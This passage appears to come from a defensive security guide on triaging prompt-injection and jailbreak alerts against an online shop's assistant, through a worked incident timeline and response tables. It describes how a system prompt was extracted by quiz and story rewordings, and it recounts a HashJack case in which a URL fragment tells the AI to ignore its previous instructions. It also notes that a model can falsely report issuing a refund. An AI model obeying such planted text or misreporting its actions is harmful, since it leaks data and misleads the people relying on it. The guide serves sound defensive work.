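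By contrast, suppose 40 employees use an internal agent that can approve payments to suppliers, and send it 400 requests a day. The same detector would raise about four false alerts a day, which together take an hour to review. The analyst can ask the employee what happened, and a real attempt could mean that an intruder has taken over the employee's account, so every blocked attempt deserves an alert.

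Blocked indirect injections deserve more attention than blocked chat messages in both settings, because they show that somebody has put hostile text into a source the application reads. Datadog recommends tracing the source of these injections even though the guardrail stopped every attempt.

The shop falls between the two cases because its assistant is public but can move money. It should store and count single blocked prompts, and raise alerts when a failed refund call looks deliberate, when a user rewords a blocked prompt, or when the assistant complies after a series of blocks. Elastic's "building block" rules suit single blocked prompts because their alerts are hidden from the analyst by default. If the shop deleted blocked prompts, the analyst investigating the prompt leak would see the answer but not the fourteen attempts that led to it.

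### When two signals are really one

Agreement between several detectors adds little evidence if they all react to the same words. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of its AI threat protection, Defender relies on Azure OpenAI's content filtering for alerts triggered by prompts, and it picks up jailbreak flags from Prompt Shields. A Prompt Shields verdict and the resulting Defender alert are therefore a single detection.

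Elastic's rules can overlap in a similar way. *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* (2024) detects repeated blocks by Bedrock's content filter, including blocks for prompt attacks. A customer whose messages are blocked several times can set off both this rule and the one for repeated violations. Each rule has a score of 47, which Elastic rates as medium. A team that added the scores would get 94, which is in Elastic's critical band, even though both alerts came from the same blocked messages.

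The size of the error is easiest to see in odds. Among the shop's requests, the odds that one is a bypass attempt are 1 to 999. If a detector has recall r and false positive rate f, a flag changes the odds to

odds after = odds before × r / f

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is a bypass attempt, and a phrase rule catches 50% of attempts and flags 1% of harmless requests. A match multiplies the odds of an attempt by 50, which raises the probability to about 5%. If a classifier with the same two rates also flagged the request, and its errors were independent of the rule's, the odds would rise by another factor of 50 and the probability would be about 71%.

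But suppose the classifier learned the same override phrases as the rule. It then flags 90% of the attempts that the rule caught and 60% of the harmless messages that the rule flagged by mistake. The second flag multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so the chance that the message is an attack rises only from 5% to 7%. An analyst who treated the two flags as independent would wrongly conclude that it was probably an attack.

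A signal from another part of the log can add much more. If a failed refund call accompanies 20% of attempts and 0.5% of harmless requests, it multiplies the odds of an attempt by 40, and together with the phrase match it raises the chance to about 67%. Even these two signals aren't completely independent, since a frustrated customer with an old order may use odd phrases and ask for a refund that the tool rejects.

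To measure the overlap, the shop can take a few hundred closed alerts in which the phrase rule flagged a harmless message and count how many of those messages the classifier also flagged. If the classifier flags 1% of all harmless messages but 60% of these, the rule and the classifier should count as nearly one signal in the ranking. The shop should repeat the count after retraining the classifier, because new training examples can change which mistakes the two have in common.

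## Investigating an alert

An analyst who opens an alert has to find out what happened, who caused it and whether it is still going on. For example, either a bored customer or a thief could have triggered the shop's alert about fourteen blocked attempts. Suppose the log for Tuesday 15 September 2026 contains these events for a customer with the pseudonym u-5e07.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:02 | u-5e07 signs in and opens the chat |
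| 19:04–19:09 | Five requests for the assistant's hidden instructions; the guardrail blocks all five |
| 19:11–19:16 | A new chat with five requests to translate or summarise the instructions; the guardrail blocks all five |
| 19:18–19:22 | A third chat with four requests to put the instructions in a story; the guardrail blocks all four |
| 19:24 | A request for a quiz about "the house rules of a shop helper"; the guardrail lets it through |
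| 19:24 | The answer contains a sentence from the system prompt, and the SIEM raises an alert |
| 19:31 | An analyst opens the alert |

### Copy the record first

The analyst first saves the three conversations, the guardrail's verdicts, the tool calls, the retrieved documents, and the versions of the model and system prompt. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making copies before containment, the steps that stop an attack from doing more damage. Some of those steps destroy evidence. For an assistant that remembers earlier chats, the framework's containment measures include resetting its memory and purging the conversation history, which could delete the attacker's messages.

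In its April 2026 advice on AI incidents, Microsoft recommends the opposite order, stopping ongoing harm first and investigating in parallel. The two approaches rarely conflict if the shop has a script that copies a session in a few seconds. The analyst can freeze a store credit immediately because that deletes nothing, but should copy the session before deleting a poisoned review. If the log shows that the session is still active and money is moving, the analyst should stop the payment even if the copy is incomplete.

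The copy needs the same access controls as the original and an exemption from the shop's normal deletion schedule.

### Read the whole session

The alert points to a sentence in one answer saying that the assistant may discuss only the shop's goods. The assistant could use almost the same sentence to refuse a customer who asked for gardening tips. The fourteen earlier messages make an ordinary refusal implausible here, but ten of them are in other sessions, so the analyst has to read every recent session on the account.

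Earlier messages can also clear the customer, for example if u-5e07 had pasted a suspicious email and asked whether the shop sent it. Later messages can make the case more urgent, for example if a refund request follows the leak.

Some jailbreak sessions contain violent or sexual material, and reading it for days strains analysts. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers during long incident responses.

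### Find out who wrote the hostile text

Someone other than the account holder may have written the text that triggered the alert, so the analyst should search for the flagged words in the customer's messages, the retrieved documents and the tool results. In this case, the flagged words appear only in messages from u-5e07's account.

In a March 2026 playbook, Microsoft's incident response team describes a case where an outsider wrote the text. The playbook has five steps: find out which AI tools people use, monitor prompts, restrict what the tools can reach, investigate and respond, and keep overseeing the tools. The team works through these steps using a constructed scenario about a finance analyst who is emailed a link to an article on a trusted news site.

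The web address has extra text after a # sign. Browsers normally use this part, called the fragment, to jump to a place on the page, and they don't send it to the website. Here, the fragment contains an instruction to the AI to ignore its previous instructions and summarise the article as highly negative. When the finance analyst opens the link and clicks "Summarize this article" in an AI tool that the company has not approved, the tool puts the whole address into the model's prompt. The model therefore receives the attacker's instruction and may write a misleading summary. Microsoft bases the scenario on a known technique called HashJack.

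A phrase rule might raise an alert under the finance analyst's name. The news page contains no hidden instructions, so an investigator who opens it may conclude that the finance analyst typed the instruction that triggered the alert. The website's log doesn't show the instruction either, because it omits the fragment of the web address that contains it. The investigator has to look at the full prompt, which includes the whole address, and at the email that delivered the address.

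Treating the finance analyst as the attacker would be a mistake because, as Microsoft points out, the analyst did nothing unsafe. Locking their account would stop their work without affecting whoever sent the email. Colleagues might have received the same link, and anyone else who summarised the article would get the same slanted result. An accusation would also discourage staff from reporting odd summaries. The analyst did use an unapproved tool, but that is a separate and much smaller matter, which the company can deal with by offering an approved one.

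The finance analyst may have been testing the trick themselves if no email or web page contained the link and their browser history showed several versions of the fragment.

This investigation would be harder than the playbook suggests. The playbook relies on Purview's audit logs for a detailed trail of prompts, but according to Microsoft's own June playbook, those logs don't contain the full text. A company may also have no prompt log for a tool it hasn't approved. The email could then be the only remaining copy of the instruction. A phrase rule might not even fire, because the fragment has underscores instead of spaces between its words.

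### Check the answers and tool calls

The analyst then has to find out what the attempt achieved. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests asking whether anyone got past a guardrail, whether the answers contained harmful or sensitive material, and whether anyone manipulated data or systems. For u-5e07, the analyst compares the quiz with the system prompt and finds that one sentence of the prompt leaked.

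The assistant's account of events is poor evidence, because a model can write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. The order system's records are more reliable. If they show a successful lookup or refund after 19:24, the incident is a possible theft rather than a minor leak.

If an investigator pastes the quiz request into the assistant to see if it works again, the result may differ from the original. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the application usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early in an answer can change everything after it. The conditions may also differ, because the original request came after other messages in the chat, and somebody may have updated the model, the system prompt or a retrieved page since then.

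Suppose the quiz request leaks the prompt 5% of the time. The chance that ten reruns show no leak is

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A few failed reruns therefore don't cast doubt on the saved answer. A successful rerun shows that the weakness exists, but not what u-5e07 saw. This is why the Coalition for Secure AI tells organisations to keep the raw output.

Reruns are more useful for testing a fix. The shop would need 59 consecutive reruns without a leak to be about 95% confident that this wording now works less than 5% of the time. It should run them on a test copy of the assistant whose refund tool can't move money. Microsoft also recommends watching the live system for a while after each fix, because a single successful test proves little.

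### Compare the account with its own history

Elastic includes an investigation guide with its rule for repeated guardrail violations. It advises analysts to check whether the account should be taking this kind of action, whether the activity took place at a normal time of day, and whether the account was involved in other alerts in the past 48 hours. Analysts should also read the account's prompts and the model's answers from the past 24 hours. If the account seems to have been taken over, they should use activity from the same 24 hours to determine which models and data the intruder reached.

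The guide suits investigations of a company's own staff, whose jobs determine what they should be doing. No customer of the shop has a reason to ask for the system prompt fifteen times, so checking for a reason doesn't separate a curious customer from a thief. The time of day is useful only when compared with the customer's own habits, because people shop at all hours. A 24-hour window could miss a password change from two days earlier. The guide's triage steps don't include checking who wrote the flagged text, so an investigator who followed only those steps might blame the finance analyst in Microsoft's scenario.

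For u-5e07, the analyst should look at several months of sign-ins, changes to the password or email address, and earlier chats. A familiar phone and network would suggest that the real customer was playing with the assistant. A password reset from an unfamiliar address shortly before the chat would suggest that the account was stolen.

Elastic also recommends disabling or limiting the account while investigating and responding. That is reasonable if the account can access other systems, but excessive if it belongs to a customer who has only asked for a quiz, and far worse if the account in the alert is the shop's shared service identity.

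### Search for the same pattern elsewhere

The analyst should first search all messages for the wording that worked. Searching only blocked messages would miss anyone who used the quiz request on their first try and never triggered a block. A second search, of all answers for the leaked sentence, can find cases where the customer used different wording. Both searches should go back at least to the date when the current model or system prompt went live.

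Investigators next search linked accounts and retrieved documents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also suggests checking whether the assistant sent data outside the organisation and whether anyone changed its plugins or permissions.

The results can change who should respond. If forty customers sent the same quiz request, it is probably circulating online, and the application's owner needs to fix the assistant so the SOC doesn't have to deal with forty accounts. If several accounts had password resets from the address that u-5e07 used, a thief is probably working through stolen accounts.

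### Two endings to the same alert

The table shows two ways the case could continue. In the first, a curious customer typed the messages, and in the second, somebody had stolen the account.

| Time (UTC) | Curious customer | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| 18:51 | No activity | A password reset from an address new to the account |
| 19:02 | Sign-in from the customer's usual phone | Sign-in from the new address with a new browser |
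| 19:26 | The customer writes "Ha, it worked" and asks about descaling a kettle | The assistant looks up four of the account's orders and gives the customer's home address and phone number |
| 19:29 | The customer closes the chat | The session stays open |
| 19:33 | The analyst saves the record | The analyst saves the record and ends the session |
| 19:45 | A search finds no similar messages | A search finds two more accounts with password resets from the same address |
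| 19:55 | The analyst closes the case and reports the quiz wording to the application's owner | The analyst declares an incident covering three accounts |

The curious customer bypassed the rules but learned nothing of value, since anyone can ask the assistant about something else and find that it discusses only the shop's goods. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, an open community of security specialists, says in its advice on staff training that not every successful prompt injection needs reporting or escalation. This one needs a note and a better guardrail, but no action against the customer.

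The stolen account is much more serious than the prompt leak. All four orders belonged to the signed-in account, so the lookup tool's ownership check passed and no call failed. The thief didn't need the leaked sentence to see the orders. The alert was still useful, because it led the analyst to the sign-in records.

The password reset and the two other accounts are the evidence of theft. Without those, a new address and browser could mean the customer had bought a laptop. The shop could then end the session and ask the user to confirm a code sent to the email address or phone number it had on file before that evening. This takes an honest customer a minute and keeps out a thief who doesn't control that email account or phone.

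In the second ending, the real customer is a victim, so the shop should contact them using their old contact details. It may also have to report the disclosure of personal data. The rules and deadlines vary by country and industry, so the shop should involve a lawyer early.

### Choose a response that fits the finding

| Finding | Response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| False positive or approved test | No action on the account | None for the customer |
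| Curious customer, nothing lost | No action, or a message that the assistant can't share its instructions | A message may encourage some people to try again |
| One account keeps rewording blocked messages | A rate limit | Someone with many accounts can avoid it |
| Stolen customer account | End all sessions and require a new password | The customer has to prove who they are |
| Stolen model key | Revoke and replace the key | The assistant may stop until it has the new key |
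| Unexplained refund calls | Disable the refund tool | Staff have to issue refunds by hand |
| Instructions planted in a review | Copy the review, then remove it | An innocent reviewer may complain |
| A missing check in a tool | A fix by the application's owner | It may take days |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends reversible containment. For example, if an assistant misuses its tools, the centre suggests switching to read-only tools or requiring approval for high-impact actions. At the shop, order lookups would keep working while staff approved each refund. These restrictions wouldn't help with the stolen account, because the lookups revealed the address.

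OWASP recommends throttling accounts with an unusual volume of queries. u-5e07 sent 15 messages in 20 minutes, too few to trigger a limit on all messages, but a limit on blocked messages would have slowed the account. If the shop had imposed a ten-minute wait after every five blocks, the quiz request would have come about 15 minutes later, which might have given an analyst time to notice.

A thief who knows the password can sign back in after the shop revokes their session, so the shop also has to reset the password, using contact details that the thief hasn't changed. For the same reason, the shop shouldn't warn a suspected thief in the chat window.

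Some fixes need several stages. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters or restricting access. It spends the next 24 hours looking for related cases and extending those measures, and then changes the classifier or the system itself. At the shop, blocking the phrase "house rules" would be a first-hour measure, but Microsoft calls lists of blocked phrases a losing proposition as a permanent solution.

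Teams can automate some of these responses. Microsoft recommends Sentinel playbooks (automated workflows) for actions such as revoking an agent's credentials or collecting the full history of prompts and answers. Collecting the history automatically is safe if the copy has proper access controls. Automatically locking the user's account after every jailbreak alert is unsafe because it would lock out the finance analyst before anyone had read the prompt.

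### Record the finding

In introducing its June playbook, Microsoft (2026) says an investigation should determine whether the activity was normal use, a policy violation or a sign of compromise. These categories don't identify who wrote the hostile text. A customer who asks about a kettle and triggers a planted instruction is using the assistant normally, even though someone else has attacked it. The case record should therefore list the author of the text separately from the account used in the session.

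The case record should include the outcome, the evidence for it, the response, and anything the analyst couldn't establish. "Undetermined" is an acceptable finding if the logs are incomplete. An analyst who has to choose between "attack" and "false positive" will sometimes guess, and the guess then distorts the rule's measured precision and any classifier trained on closed cases. If money or personal data may still be at risk, an undetermined case should go to a more senior analyst instead of being closed.

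Pandey and Bhujang found in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that an attacker's text can mislead an AI assistant that reads the alert. A person therefore has to review the assistant's verdict.

For the curious customer, the record could read: "The attempt leaked one harmless sentence. The account holder probably typed the text, since it came from their usual phone and network. The application made no tool calls. I reported the quiz wording to the application's owner." If the customer writes the next day to say they weren't at home that evening, another analyst can see that the finding depended on the phone, and reopen the case from there.
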